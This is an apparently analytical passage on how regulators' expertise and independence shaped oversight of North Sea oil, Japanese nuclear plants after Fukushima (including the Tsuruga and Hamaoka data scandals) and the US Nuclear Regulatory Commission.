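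Leaks of oil and gas are more informative because they happen often and can lead to explosions. Provisional figures in HSE's *Hydrocarbon Releases* (2026) show 92 releases in 2024 and 67 in 2025. Releases classed as significant fell from 27 to 19, and there were no major ones in either year. *Health & Safety Insight 2025* (2025), from the industry body OEUK, reports five years without a major release by the end of 2024, though injury rates rose that year. The severity labels need some care, since minutes of a May 2025 meeting, published by HSE (2025), mention significant gas releases in 2024 that were put in a lower class because of where they happened or how likely they were to escalate.

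None of this isolates the effect of safety cases. For example, the government ordered operators to fit or move emergency shutdown valves almost immediately after the disaster, and those valves would have reduced the danger from pipelines under any system of oversight.

HSE's inspections show that operators with accepted safety cases still do badly at things they claimed in those cases to do well. In 2021 HSE made 114 inspections, raised 752 cases of non-compliance and assessed 57 safety cases. The training company Astutis, summarising HSE's report for 2024, says that inspectors rated 30% of the topics they assessed as poor or worse, with maintenance and the control of work among the weakest. Control of work includes permits, the system that failed on Piper Alpha. Inspectors are at least finding these problems, which their predecessors failed to do in June 1988.

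Counts of inspections and assessments are weak evidence of whether HSE has enough people who can find flaws in a safety case. The early independent research was unfavourable, though it concerned HSE's willingness to act more than its skill. For *Power, Ideology and the Regulation of Safety*, Whyte (1999) interviewed offshore workers, managers and front-line inspectors during an industry cost-cutting drive. He concluded that the new system had failed to protect the workforce and that HSE had let it deteriorate. His framework is openly Marxist, and interviews cannot establish accident rates, but his evidence is first-hand. Woolfson complained in the Times Higher Education that regulators who found serious management failures on the platform Piper Bravo, some nearly a year old, had merely asked its owners for a written reply within 28 days.

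Workers and companies still disagree about conditions offshore. At the May 2025 meeting a union representative said maintenance backlogs were not being dealt with, while OEUK reported that backlog hours had kept falling in 2024.

### "Paper safety"

The best-known criticism of safety cases comes from military aviation. On 2 September 2006 an RAF Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan after leaking fuel touched a hot pipe, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer, led the official review and found that the danger had existed for decades. The aircraft's safety case, finished shortly before the accident, had been the best chance to find it.

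BAE Systems, the manufacturer, drew up the safety case with a project team at the Ministry of Defence, and QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. *The Nimrod Review*, in an extract published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, calls the result "a lamentable job from start to finish". *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) reports that the case did not properly deal with 40% of the risks, including the one that destroyed the aircraft, or address the lack of a fire suppression system where the fire broke out. The paper also reports that the engineers and crews at the Nimrod's base had no part in writing the case, that few of them knew it existed, and that officials signed it off at a PowerPoint presentation.

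Haddon-Cave thought that many military safety cases had similar faults. Consultants, some of whom had never seen the aircraft, wrote long documents to show that it was safe instead of looking for ways it might not be. They gave trivial hazards as much space as catastrophic ones. He called this "paper safety". It resembles Wagner's information capture, except that the volume of paper also misled the people who had commissioned it.

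He also pointed out that Cullen had heard much the same about railways during his later inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash. A former railway inspector told Cullen that auditors tended to follow paper trails without checking what happened in practice, perhaps because they lacked the skill, and that they seldom asked whether the safety case itself was any good. Haddon-Cave cites the safety engineer Tim Kelly, who says that a safety case needs someone able to write it and someone able to challenge it, and that the challenger is too often missing.

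The Nimrod case applies only partly to the North Sea. The ministry both flew the aircraft and approved the argument that it was safe, whereas an oil company has to satisfy HSE. The ministry did have an independent adviser, but this did not prevent the accident. An outside check does little good if the checker does not test the argument or is ignored.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, which he called "invaluable" when used properly. He recommended renaming them "risk cases", keeping them short, and having the people who fly and maintain the aircraft help write them. In *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, a speech to the offshore industry, Haddon-Cave (2013) warned organisations not to "outsource your thinking" when they hire consultants.

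Other defenders stress how much the regime requires of operators. Nancy Leveson, an American safety engineer, had suggested that companies favoured this style of regulation for their own reasons. Wilkinson replied in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* that complying was neither cheap nor easy, and that it made companies take much more responsibility for managing their risks. While unions feared the effects of cost cuts, Cullen told Energy Voice that the industry and government had carried out all his recommendations and that he saw no sign of a lapse.

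Wilkinson's point answers the criticism that safety cases are a soft option, but nobody has yet shown that they work. Sujan et al. (2016) cite studies, including one by Leveson, that found little evidence that safety cases are an effective tool for regulators. Safety-case researchers have also raised the question, including Habli (2020) in *Safety Cases*. A fair test would be hard to arrange, but a modest version could plant errors in a sample of safety cases and count how many the regulator's assessors find.

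## Japan's nuclear regulators before and after Fukushima

Britain took offshore safety away from its energy department after Piper Alpha, but Japan left nuclear safety inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power until after the accident at Fukushima Daiichi, a Pacific coast plant owned by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the plant off from the grid, and less than an hour later a tsunami flooded most of its emergency power equipment. Three reactors lost cooling and their cores melted.

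Two official inquiries reported in July 2012. The cabinet had appointed one, the Investigation Committee, and the Diet, Japan's parliament, had appointed the other, the Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission (the Diet commission). Both severely criticised the regulator but explained its failure differently.

### A regulator inside the industry ministry

The government set up the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), in 2001 within the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which wanted Japan to build more reactors. NISA's officials belonged to the ministry's ordinary career system, so they usually moved on after two or three years, sometimes to jobs promoting the industry they had been checking. By the time an official knew enough to argue with TEPCO's engineers, who stayed for decades, the official's next posting was close.

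From 2003 a separate body, the Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization (JNES), gave NISA technical support. JNES specialists did some inspections and ran calculations to check the operators' safety analyses. A third body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, wrote the guides that reviewers applied. Japan therefore had people who could check the operators' analyses, but they worked in a different organisation from the officials who could order a company to act on the results.

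The consequences showed on the first day of the accident, according to the *Executive Summary of the Final Report* (2012) by the Investigation Committee on the Accident at Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations. NISA's director-general, Nobuaki Terasaka, went to ask Prime Minister Naoto Kan to declare a nuclear emergency. Kan asked about the state of the reactors and the relevant law, but neither Terasaka, who had a degree in economics, nor the officials with him could answer adequately. At the government's emergency centre, hardly anyone knew that TEPCO's head office was getting information from the plant by video link. Nobody thought to ask for a terminal or send NISA staff to the head office.

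The next day Kan asked whether pumping seawater into a reactor could restart the nuclear chain reaction. NISA's deputy head, the chairman of the Nuclear Safety Commission and a senior TEPCO executive were in the room. The committee judged that none of them gave a proper answer, so the TEPCO executive did no better than the regulators on this basic question.

### What TEPCO knew about tsunamis

TEPCO designed the plant in the 1960s for a tsunami of about 3 metres. In 2002 it raised the figure to 5.7 metres, using a method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers, whose tsunami committee included many power-company employees. NISA raised no objection. The power industry had helped write the standard it had to meet, as the oil industry had with the American Petroleum Institute's drilling rules.

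The same year, a government earthquake research body concluded that a large tsunami-generating earthquake could strike anywhere along the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima. TEPCO's engineers modelled such an earthquake in 2008 and got a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres at the plant, where four of the six reactors stood on ground 10 metres above sea level. Their managers doubted the result, asked the civil engineers' society to study the question, and built no new defences in the meantime. According to the Investigation Committee's interim report of December 2011, TEPCO gave NISA the figure on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

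For nearly three years, TEPCO had a tsunami calculation that NISA didn't know about. Even with many tsunami experts on staff, NISA could have missed it, but those experts could have done their own calculation because the research body's conclusion was public.

NISA had been warned in 2009, when a seismologist on one of its panels asked why TEPCO had left out the Jogan tsunami, which struck the same coast in 869. At NISA's request, TEPCO estimated that such a tsunami would reach 8.6 to 9.2 metres. That was too low to reach the reactor buildings but well above the seawater pumps, which stood at 4 metres and carried heat away from the reactors. NISA's officials understood that the pumps would flood but did not order TEPCO to protect them. The 2011 tsunami reached about 15 metres in places, so defences against a 9-metre tsunami would not have kept it out, and it is hard to say how much an order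 in 2009 would have helped.

### Blackouts and severe accidents

A station blackout is the loss of all alternating-current power at a plant, both from the grid and from its own generators. In its 1990 design guide, the Nuclear Safety Commission told reviewers that they did not need to consider a long blackout, because the power lines or generators would soon be repaired. The Diet commission uncovered that when the regulator reviewed this rule a few years later, it kept the rule and asked the power companies to write the justification. This is an extreme case of judgment dependence, because the regulator relied on the companies for the reasons behind its own decision.

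Japan also left preparations for severe accidents, in which the core suffers serious damage, largely to the companies. From 1992 they drew up voluntary plans. The Investigation Committee found that these plans covered only accidents that began with a failure inside the plant, not those caused by earthquakes or tsunamis. One reason was the limits of the standard tool, probabilistic safety assessment, which estimates how likely different chains of failures are. Before the accident, specialists had an established version for earthquakes but not for tsunamis or other outside events. Workload was another reason, because re-checking the plants against newer earthquake rules took priority over assessing outside hazards, which some people had suggested doing earlier.

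NISA had also learned of measures that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission required after the attacks of September 2001 to keep a plant's fuel cool if the plant lost large areas to fire or explosion. The Diet commission found that NISA did not pass these measures on to the companies, and thought the measures might have prevented the accident if TEPCO had adopted them.

### Competence or capture

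The Investigation Committee, which interviewed 772 people, focused mainly on NISA's capacity. It found that NISA had too few staff to learn much from foreign regulators and put domestic paperwork first. It wanted the next regulator to have more people, a suitable budget and its own specialist skills. It also found that NISA and the other authorities had known they needed to revise Japan's guides in line with international standards, but mostly had not done so.

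The Diet commission blamed the accident on collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. It said the power companies used their greater knowledge and their trade federation to press the regulators to delay or soften new rules. The regulators let the companies handle awkward matters voluntarily, which also spared the regulators direct responsibility. Both sides worried that tougher rules would force plants to close or would strengthen lawsuits against existing plants. The commission called this regulatory capture and said the regulators' lack of expertise was one cause.

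Under Carpenter and Moss's test, the industry must have intended the policy change and at least partly caused it. The lobbying over new rules comes closer to meeting that test than anything in the record of the Minerals Management Service. The 2008 tsunami figure doesn't meet it, because TEPCO did not need to influence NISA over a result NISA had never seen.

The Diet commission was right that the two failings can feed each other. An official who cannot answer an engineer's argument for delay has little basis for rejecting it, and after enough of these meetings may routinely give way. But a lack of expertise does not explain everything. NISA's officials did not need to match TEPCO's engineers to see that a 9-metre wave would cover pumps at 4 metres. They also knew enough to act on the American measures and the international standards, but they were unwilling to impose costs on companies whose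 success their own ministry wanted.

TEPCO's own expertise was also limited. At Daiichi's Unit 3, staff shut down an emergency cooling system before they had a replacement ready, and the reactor went without water for more than six hours. At TEPCO's other Fukushima plant, Daini, staff checked that the next source of water worked before switching, though they still had outside power and were under less strain. TEPCO's later investigation of itself was also weak. In its *Wrap-up and Recommendations*, the Investigation Committee complained that the company had not evaluated important radiation readings from inside the containment until the committee required it to, and had not resolved contradictions between employees' accounts and the physical evidence.

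The committee nevertheless thought that in a future emergency the government should leave the work on site to the operator, which knows the plant best, and step in only if the operator's response is inadequate. The government would then need someone able to judge whether the response is adequate.

### The Nuclear Regulation Authority

Parliament abolished NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission in 2012. The Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) replaced them on 19 September that year, with five commissioners and a secretariat. It is attached to the environment ministry, but no minister can tell it what to decide.

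Many of the secretariat's first staff came from NISA, so the law also bars staff from transferring to offices that promote nuclear power, although it allowed exceptions in special cases for the first five years. An inspector who angers a power company no longer has to worry about later working for that company's supporters in METI. The drawback is that specialists who join the NRA have fewer jobs to move to afterwards.

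The Nuclear Regulation Authority's *Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025*, which covers the year to March 2026, describes the agency's other safeguards. Commissioners may not take donations from nuclear companies while in office. They must publish any donations they received in the three years before, along with details of their students who went to work for the companies. When the NRA wants an outside expert's advice on a particular plant, it checks whether that person has recently worked for the operator or earned 500,000 yen or more from it in a year. The commissioners normally meet in public and stream the meetings online, and staff publish notes of their own meetings with companies.

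The NRA absorbed JNES on 1 March 2014, according to the NRA's *Reference Materials* for the same annual report. The merger corrected the most obvious flaw in the old arrangement by putting the people who could check an operator's calculations in the same organisation as those who could reject its application.

Staffing is harder to fix. At the start of 2026 the NRA had 1,083 staff, or 94.6% of its authorised posts, a far better position than Britain's offshore inspectorate was in at the time of Piper Alpha. It holds its own entrance exam for nuclear engineering graduates. But it now hires fewer people with experience, possibly because they have become harder to recruit. It took on 46 in fiscal 2023, 23 in fiscal 2024 and 25 in fiscal 2025. The NRA also pays for nuclear courses at universities and technical colleges, many of which said they would struggle to keep the courses going once the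 subsidy ended.

New staff work towards qualifications in inspection, safety review, emergency management, radiation control and safeguards (the checks that nuclear material does not go into weapons). Each qualification has basic, intermediate and advanced levels. The NRA awarded these qualifications to 114 people in fiscal 2025. A few employees leave their normal duties to train full time. Until May 2025 these trainees had to qualify in all five fields, but now they can choose two or more. Offshore inspectors in the Gulf of Mexico had nothing comparable before the Macondo blowout.

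In early 2026 a team from the International Atomic Energy Agency, including 18 experts from 17 countries, reviewed the NRA. The team praised its leadership and openness but advised it to plan several years ahead for the expertise it needs to make independent decisions. The team also suggested that the government let the NRA hire more flexibly and give its staff more mobility.

### Tsuruga: an examiner compares two logs

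To restart a reactor after 2011, a company has to show the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) that the reactor meets stricter standards, which forbid putting buildings important to safety on top of an active fault. Most of the evidence comes from the company, which drills the boreholes and pays for the surveys.

Japan Atomic Power Company applied to restart Unit 2 at Tsuruga, on the Sea of Japan coast, where geologists suspected that a fault under the site might be active. Its evidence included borehole logs, which describe the rock at each depth. At a public review meeting on 7 February 2020, an examiner from the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) pointed out that some of the descriptions differed from those in logs the company had submitted earlier. The company had replaced its geologists' naked-eye observations with findings from thin slices of rock viewed under a microscope, without saying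 so. The examiner discovered this without an informant, and the NRA's *Results of the Inspection into the Rewriting of Borehole Logs at Tsuruga Unit 2* (2022) records the discovery.

*Watchdog halts Tsuruga nuclear safety assessment after data tampering* (Japan Today, 2021) reports that the alterations made the fault look less active. That points to a motive, but NRA inspectors could not confirm that the company meant to mislead them. After ten rounds of inspection at its head office, they attributed the problem to poor document management. The company had decided in 2017 to use the microscope findings when classifying rock from the fault. Later that year, it found many errors in its review papers and overwrote the visual descriptions while trying to make all the papers match a single database. The geologists' original observation cards were intact.

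The NRA stopped the review in August 2021 and accepted only in October 2022 that the company had fixed its procedures. It rated the case at the third of four severity levels because it relies on applicants to supply accurate information and because the false logs had taken up a great deal of staff time. In November 2024 it refused the restart because the company had not ruled out an active fault beneath the reactor. This was the first refusal under the new standards. NISA's history gives little reason to think it would have done the same.

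### Hamaoka: an informant, not an examiner

Hamaoka, Chubu Electric Power's only nuclear plant, stands on the Pacific coast in an area where seismologists expect a very large earthquake. The government asked Chubu to shut it down after Fukushima. Chubu applied in 2014 and 2015 to restart Units 3 and 4.

A central question in the review was how hard the ground could shake. Chubu told the NRA that, for each earthquake scenario, it generated 20 artificial sets of seismic waves under different conditions, calculated their average and used the set closest to that average as the representative. *Origin and Motivation of Data Fabrication of Design Basis Seismic Ground Motion* (Kamisawa, 2026) explains, using Chubu's own report to the regulator, that the company actually did something else. Kamisawa writes for the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center, which campaigns against nuclear power, but the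 account is based on Chubu's admissions.

From about 2012, Chubu's staff generated batch after batch of 20 waves until the representative wave came out close to what they wanted. After an NRA review meeting in May 2018, they began picking the wave they wanted first and then choosing 19 others to make it look average. At that meeting, the regulator had told Chubu to assume a more severe case, in which a nearby fault could rupture from a depth of 5 km instead of 8. The NRA's examiners knew enough to demand the tougher assumption, but Chubu's staff undid at least part of its effect by choosing the data.

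An example with invented numbers shows how much each method could achieve. Suppose that the peak shaking in honestly generated waves averages 1,000 units and varies from wave to wave with a standard deviation of 150. The average of a batch of 20 then has a standard deviation of 150 ÷ √20, or about 34. If staff generate 100 batches and keep the lowest, its average will typically be about 2.5 × 34 = 85 below the true figure, so the representative comes out near 915. With the second method they can start from a wave of 800 and find 19 others that average 800 between them. (Real waves have many frequencies, so a single number simplifies the problem.)

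In either case the examiner gets 20 waves and a representative close to their average, as the procedure describes. At Tsuruga the company had changed a document that the NRA already held, so a careful reader could compare the two versions. Chubu made its selection before it submitted anything, so even a careful examiner could not have discovered the discarded waves by checking the submitted ones.

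According to the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), it learned of the selection in February 2025 from a tip submitted through its scheme for reporting safety concerns at nuclear sites. Its staff questioned the informant and began interviewing Chubu in May. On 18 December the company told the NRA that an internal investigation had confirmed misconduct. The public found out on 5 January 2026. Jiji Press, in *Chubu Electric Withdraws N-Reactor Restart Screening Applications*, describes the source as an external whistleblower. By then the first method had been in use for about 13 years, and the applications had been under review for roughly a decade.

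Even after the questioning began, Chubu made the NRA's work harder. Inspectors found that the company had overwritten data, and the NRA's chairman said he suspected a cover-up, according to Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric Suspected of N-Plant Data Fraud Cover-Up* (2026). A committee of outside lawyers reported in September that at least 208 of 225 suspect assessments involved improper practices, including false explanations and concealment (Xinhua, *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator*, 2026). Senior managers had pressed staff to get the reactors restarted quickly, and the company had failed to act properly on two internal reports of irregularities, according to The Straits Times' *Japan's top Chubu execs to resign, application to restart nuclear reactors withdrawn*.

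The NRA had already stopped the review in January because it could no longer trust the application or its supporting documents (Nuclear Regulation Authority, *Initiatives of the Nuclear Regulation Authority*, 2026). Chubu's president and chairman resigned, and on 25 September the company withdrew its applications. On 6 November METI, the ministry that once housed NISA, ordered Chubu to draw up an improvement plan (The Straits Times, *Japan nuclear plant operator Chubu Electric ordered to improve operations*). Chubu submitted one on 26 November (*Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal*, 2026).

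Kamisawa argues that the NRA should have checked the supporting data and how Chubu produced it. That is fair, but more records would have helped only if they were genuine and complete. The NRA could have made a stronger check by generating new waves from Chubu's own model of the fault, much as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission runs independent calculations for some reactor analyses. In the invented example, the average of the NRA's own batch would usually fall between about 930 and 1,070, so a representative of 800 would stand out. A representative of 915 could be due to chance in one assessment, but not if similar results appeared in a hundred. It would take less work to require the company to fix the random settings before it runs the model and hand over every batch it produces.

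In January 2026, Shizuoka's governor asked the NRA to prevent a repeat of Chubu Electric Power's misconduct, if necessary by changing how it conducts reviews (Shizuoka Prefecture's *Request Concerning Misconduct by Chubu Electric Power* (2026)). In its annual report that spring, the NRA said only that it would consider improving the process.

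## The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission: resident inspectors and its own calculations

Until 2012, Japan kept nuclear safety regulation inside the ministry that promoted reactors. The United States had given up a similar arrangement in 1974. Before then, the Atomic Energy Commission developed reactors, encouraged power companies to buy them, and licensed them. Combining these roles became hard to defend in the early 1970s, when some scientists at the commission's own laboratories doubted that emergency cooling systems would work as claimed. Congress abolished the commission and divided its work. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened in January 1975, took over safety, and an agency later absorbed into the Department of Energy took over reactor development.

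The NRC started with experts because it inherited the old commission's regulatory staff. They had learned the technology inside an organisation that also developed it, but they would eventually retire. The NRC lists the US Navy's nuclear programme, the nuclear industry and universities among the backgrounds of its current inspectors. The navy trains people to run reactors on submarines and aircraft carriers, so the NRC can hire people with operating experience who have never worked for a power company. The offshore regulator in the Gulf of Mexico had no such source and recruited mostly from the oil industry.

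### Inspectors based at the plant

At first NRC inspectors travelled to the plants from five regional offices and spent only about a quarter of their time on site, according to the congressional audit reproduced in LegiStorm's *Is It Working*. A trial that began in June 1974 placed two inspectors where they could cover four sites between them. In 1978 the NRC began stationing resident inspectors at plants permanently. Its policy is to assign two residents to a site with one or two reactors and three to a site with three. The NRC has about 150 residents, including some at fuel factories and construction sites.

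Federal rules require the operator to give residents office space and the same access to the plant as its regular employees. Residents visit the control room, watch tests and repairs, and read the operators' logbooks and the corrective-action records, in which plant staff write down faults and what they did about them. Residents sometimes come in at night or at weekends, and they can go back the next day, unlike an offshore inspector who visits by helicopter. Workers can bring safety concerns to them directly.

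Posting resident inspectors at plants makes the NRC less dependent on the operator for data, and it gives the inspectors some of the familiarity with the technology that Downer thought outsiders lacked. They learn how one plant normally behaves, though not how its designers arrived at the design. Some proposals to post government inspectors inside AI companies follow the same model.

Working beside the same people for years could also make an inspector reluctant to challenge them. Residents must therefore disclose existing relationships with plant staff, and the NRC discourages them from attending social events with those staff. They can stay at one plant for no more than seven years. The limit used to be five, but NRC staff (1997) proposed a trial of seven to balance objectivity against experience. An NRC (2026) manual also requires residents at fuel facilities to spend a week each year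 inspecting another site, and suggests a handover of about three months between old and new residents there. A resident who moves to another plant still works on reactors, whereas officials at Japan's former regulator rotated through the whole industry ministry.

A resident also needs specialists to call on. An audit by the NRC's inspector general found that residents wanted better technical support, according to *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*, a commentary by the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the NRC. The commentary also describes a new graduate who did well in training on boiling-water reactors, one of the two main American types. The NRC then posted the graduate to a plant of the other type.

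### Checking the operator's calculations

Inspectors can't tell from watching a plant run normally whether its emergency cooling would work after a large pipe broke. Operators rely on computer models to predict this, and an overseer that can't run such models has to accept the operators' results. When Congress set up the NRC, it required the agency to have a research office, which pays national laboratories and others to develop models (usually called codes) that the agency can run itself. TRACE calculates how water, steam and heat move through a reactor during an accident. MELCOR, developed at Sandia National Laboratories, covers accidents in which the fuel melts. Researchers test the codes against experiments, including a series in Idaho in which they deliberately cut off the coolant to a small reactor.

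In a confirmatory analysis, NRC staff or their contractors build their own model of the plant from the applicant's description, simulate the same accident and compare the results. For a pipe break, one important result is the peak temperature of the metal tubes around the fuel, which has a legal limit of 2,200°F (about 1,200°C). Suppose the applicant calculates 1,900°F and the NRC calculates 2,150°F. Both results pass, but the NRC's margin is 50 degrees instead of 300, and the reviewers can ask the applicant why the results differ. The reviewers still depend on the applicant for the plant's dimensions and materials, so their check will repeat any error in those.

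In January 2012 a tube leaked in one of the new steam generators at the San Onofre plant in California. These large heat exchangers use the reactor's hot water to make steam. Neighbouring tubes had been rubbing together. An NRC team used an independent calculation of the flow and concluded that the code used by the designer, Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, had underestimated the speed of the steam and water by a factor of three to four. The NRC's analysis was better than the design analysis the operator had relied on, but it came after the leak. The operator had decided that the rules did not require NRC approval of the replacement design as a whole, so the agency had not done the calculation in time to prevent the damage. The operator closed both reactors for good in 2013.

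### Reviewers from other plants

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted, and the power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later that year. INPO sends a team to each plant roughly every two years. The team includes engineers and managers from other companies' plants, who spend about two weeks watching the work and interviewing staff. INPO then rates the plant. Its reviewers have plenty of expertise, since they may have run the same equipment the month before.

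*Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's study based largely on interviews inside the industry, explains why competitors would submit to this. After Three Mile Island, executives believed that another serious accident anywhere could turn the public and Congress against every nuclear plant, including the well-run ones. The manager of a good plant therefore had a financial reason to care about a bad plant in another state. INPO used this shared concern by telling chief executives at a private annual meeting how their plants compared, which made a poor rating embarrassing. Insurers also considered the ratings when setting premiums.

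Coglianese and colleagues' game, in which firms keep a shared hazard from the regulator, helps to explain INPO's confidentiality. Companies tell each other about their mistakes because they share the risk, which also gives them a reason not to tell the public. INPO doesn't publish its plant evaluations. NRC staff can read them but don't normally keep copies, which they might have to release. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the agency withhold other INPO safety reports because the industry had supplied them voluntarily.

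Peer pressure did not work on its own, even in Rees's account. At Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, INPO had criticised the operator's management for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that control-room staff had slept on duty. INPO's president then wrote a damning letter to the company, and its top executives left. Rees thought INPO depended on the NRC because a company that ignored its peers could still lose permission to run its plant. INPO gives the industry a second expert check, but it cannot replace the NRC's own.

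### The hole in the reactor at Davis-Besse

The Davis-Besse nuclear plant, near Toledo, Ohio, had resident inspectors, a regulator with its own codes, and visits from INPO. In March 2002 workers repairing a cracked tube on top of the reactor found a large cavity in the vessel head, the thick steel lid that helps keep the cooling water in. The water contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction but corrodes carbon steel when it leaks and concentrates. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the acid had eaten through 165 mm of carbon steel in one place, leaving only a stainless steel lining 6.35 mm thick. The lining was not designed to hold the pressure by itself. If it had burst, cooling water would have poured out of the reactor, and the plant would have relied on its emergency systems.

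The NRC had been looking for cracked tubes rather than a hole. In August 2001, after cracks turned up at other reactors, it asked the most susceptible plants to inspect their tubes by 31 December. Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait for a maintenance shutdown planned for 30 March 2002. NRC staff prepared an order to close the plant earlier. According to NIRS, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, the staff had concluded that the plant met none of the four safety principles they could apply under existing rules, and that the fifth did not help because the rules themselves were inadequate. The NRC and FirstEnergy compromised on a shutdown date of 16 February.

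FirstEnergy had given the NRC inaccurate information about its earlier inspections of the vessel head. In 1998 boric acid had covered parts of the head so thickly that workers could not see the metal, David Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists told Ideastream (2002). The company's replies to the NRC made its inspections sound much more complete than they were. In a 2006 settlement with federal prosecutors, FirstEnergy accepted that employees had knowingly misled the agency, and agreed to pay $28 million. An NRC official said the agency would have shut the plant immediately if it had known about the hole (Ideastream, *Regulating the NRC*, 2002). FirstEnergy didn't know about the hole either, but it knew its inspections had been incomplete.

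The residents had seen signs of the leak. Filters on radiation monitors inside the containment building kept clogging with boric acid and rust, and staff had to change them far more often than usual. Boric acid also built up on the air coolers there. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) that inspectors knew of signs of leakage and corrosion but did not recognise their importance or fully pass the information on. The residents had the evidence, so this was an expertise gap. The NRC also regarded FirstEnergy as a good performer, which discouraged closer questioning.

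An internal NRC task force reached a similar conclusion in autumn 2002. It judged that the NRC and the industry could have prevented the damage by following up on experience at other plants, and that the agency had failed to put together information it already held. A resident inspector might not have connected the filters at Davis-Besse with the cracks at other reactors, but someone at headquarters with both sets of facts would have had a better chance.

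The NRC's inspector general focused on the six-week delay. He concluded that senior officials had "strong justification" to order an early shutdown, as CBS News' *Feds Let Suspect Nuke Plant Run* (2002) reported, and that they held back largely because of the cost to FirstEnergy. He linked the staff's attention to cost to an agency goal of reducing "unnecessary regulatory burden", a finding that the NRC's formal response reproduces (NRC, 2003). Richard Meserve, the NRC's chairman, sharply criticised the report, according to ENR. GAO's auditors also criticised the decision. They found that the NRC had used guidance written for a different purpose and had underestimated the risk, though even its estimate exceeded the level it normally accepted. The NRC (2004) complained that a draft of the audit was not balanced.

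The missed signs mattered more than the delay, though the delay attracted most of the argument. Acid had been corroding the steel for years, so an inspection in December would probably have found nearly the same hole. But the delay does show that having experts is not enough, because NRC staff understood the danger of cracked tubes well enough to draft an order and their managers chose not to issue it. Afterwards the NRC required more thorough examinations of vessel heads and gave inspectors more training on corrosion.

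### What the oversight costs

The nuclear industry pays for most of this through fees. In recent years, operators and applicants have paid a little over $300 an hour for inspections and reviews. Reactor owners also pay an annual fee of several million dollars per reactor. Congress still sets the agency's budget, so a company cannot pay less because it dislikes an inspection.

The inspections that every plant receives take 2,012 hours a year at a typical site with two reactors (King 2026, *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*). At $300 an hour, they cost about $600,000, which a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns in 15 hours by selling electricity at $40 per megawatt-hour. The operator also has to prepare documents and make its staff available, so its full cost is higher, but the NRC's inspection time still costs little compared with closing a reactor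 for repairs.

Staff are the scarcer resource. The NRC had grown to about 4,000 employees by 2010 because it expected a wave of new reactors, but companies never built most of them, and the agency then shrank. GAO's *Nuclear Power* (2023) already reported that the NRC had trouble hiring and keeping the staff it needed to license new designs.

### Fewer people and shorter inspections

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which told the NRC to rewrite its rules and speed up licensing. The order gave the agency 18 months to decide on new reactors and 12 months to decide on licence renewals, and enforced these deadlines by capping the fees it can recover (POWER, *NRC Launches Major Reorganization as Licensing Deadlines and Reform Workload Intensify*, 2026). The NRC therefore loses money if its reviewers take too long over a difficult application.

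The agency was meanwhile losing staff. GAO's *Nuclear Power*, published in September 2026, puts the net loss between July 2024 and June 2026 at about 500 people, mostly through voluntary retirement. The total fell from 2,957 to 2,477, or 16%, according to figures from the same audit in Freedom Bunker's *The NRC Lost A Sixth Of Its Staff* (2026), a commentary that defends the reforms. These numbers understate the loss of expertise if the people leaving know more than those arriving. Bradley Crowell, an NRC commissioner, told senators in May 2026 that the agency had lost 510 people in 16 months, including many of its most experienced, and hired 59 (FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*). He expected interns and fellows to replace those who had left. But by that spring, new hires had begun to outnumber departures.

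In March 2026 the commissioners also voted to cut routine inspection hours by 38%, to about 1,250 a year at the typical site, which would keep both of its resident inspectors. Most of the cut comes from smaller or less frequent visits by specialists from the regional offices, and inspectors will do some of the work remotely when documents and interviews are enough, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) puts the cut in security inspections at 50%. By 2028 operators will also lead the mock attacks that test their own guards, while the NRC observes (Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026)).

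King, the NRC's executive director, justified the cuts by pointing to a long improvement in safety. Events that could have led towards core damage fell by about 60% over 25 years. Emergency reactor shutdowns since 2020 have run at roughly half their 2000–2004 rate, despite a slight recent rise. Serious inspection findings since 2015 have run at about 30% of their earlier rate. The shutdown figures are good evidence because they don't depend on an inspector noticing anything. The count of findings is weaker evidence, since inspectors find fewer problems when they inspect less. None of the figures shows how much of the improvement came from the inspections the NRC is now cutting. Davis-Besse also had a good reputation before workers found the hole.

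The effect of cutting inspection hours depends on which hours are cut. Suppose that 2,012 hours give inspectors an 80% chance (an invented figure) of catching a certain fault within a year, and that every hour is equally useful. With 38% fewer hours, the chance of missing the fault would rise from 0.2 to 0.2^0.62, or 0.37, so the chance of catching it would fall to 63%. The loss would be smaller if, as the NRC says, it is cutting the hours that find least. One NRC employee told CNN that inspectors "have found stuff the plants did not find", including some significant safety problems (Nilsen, 2026, *Trump has undermined the agency*).

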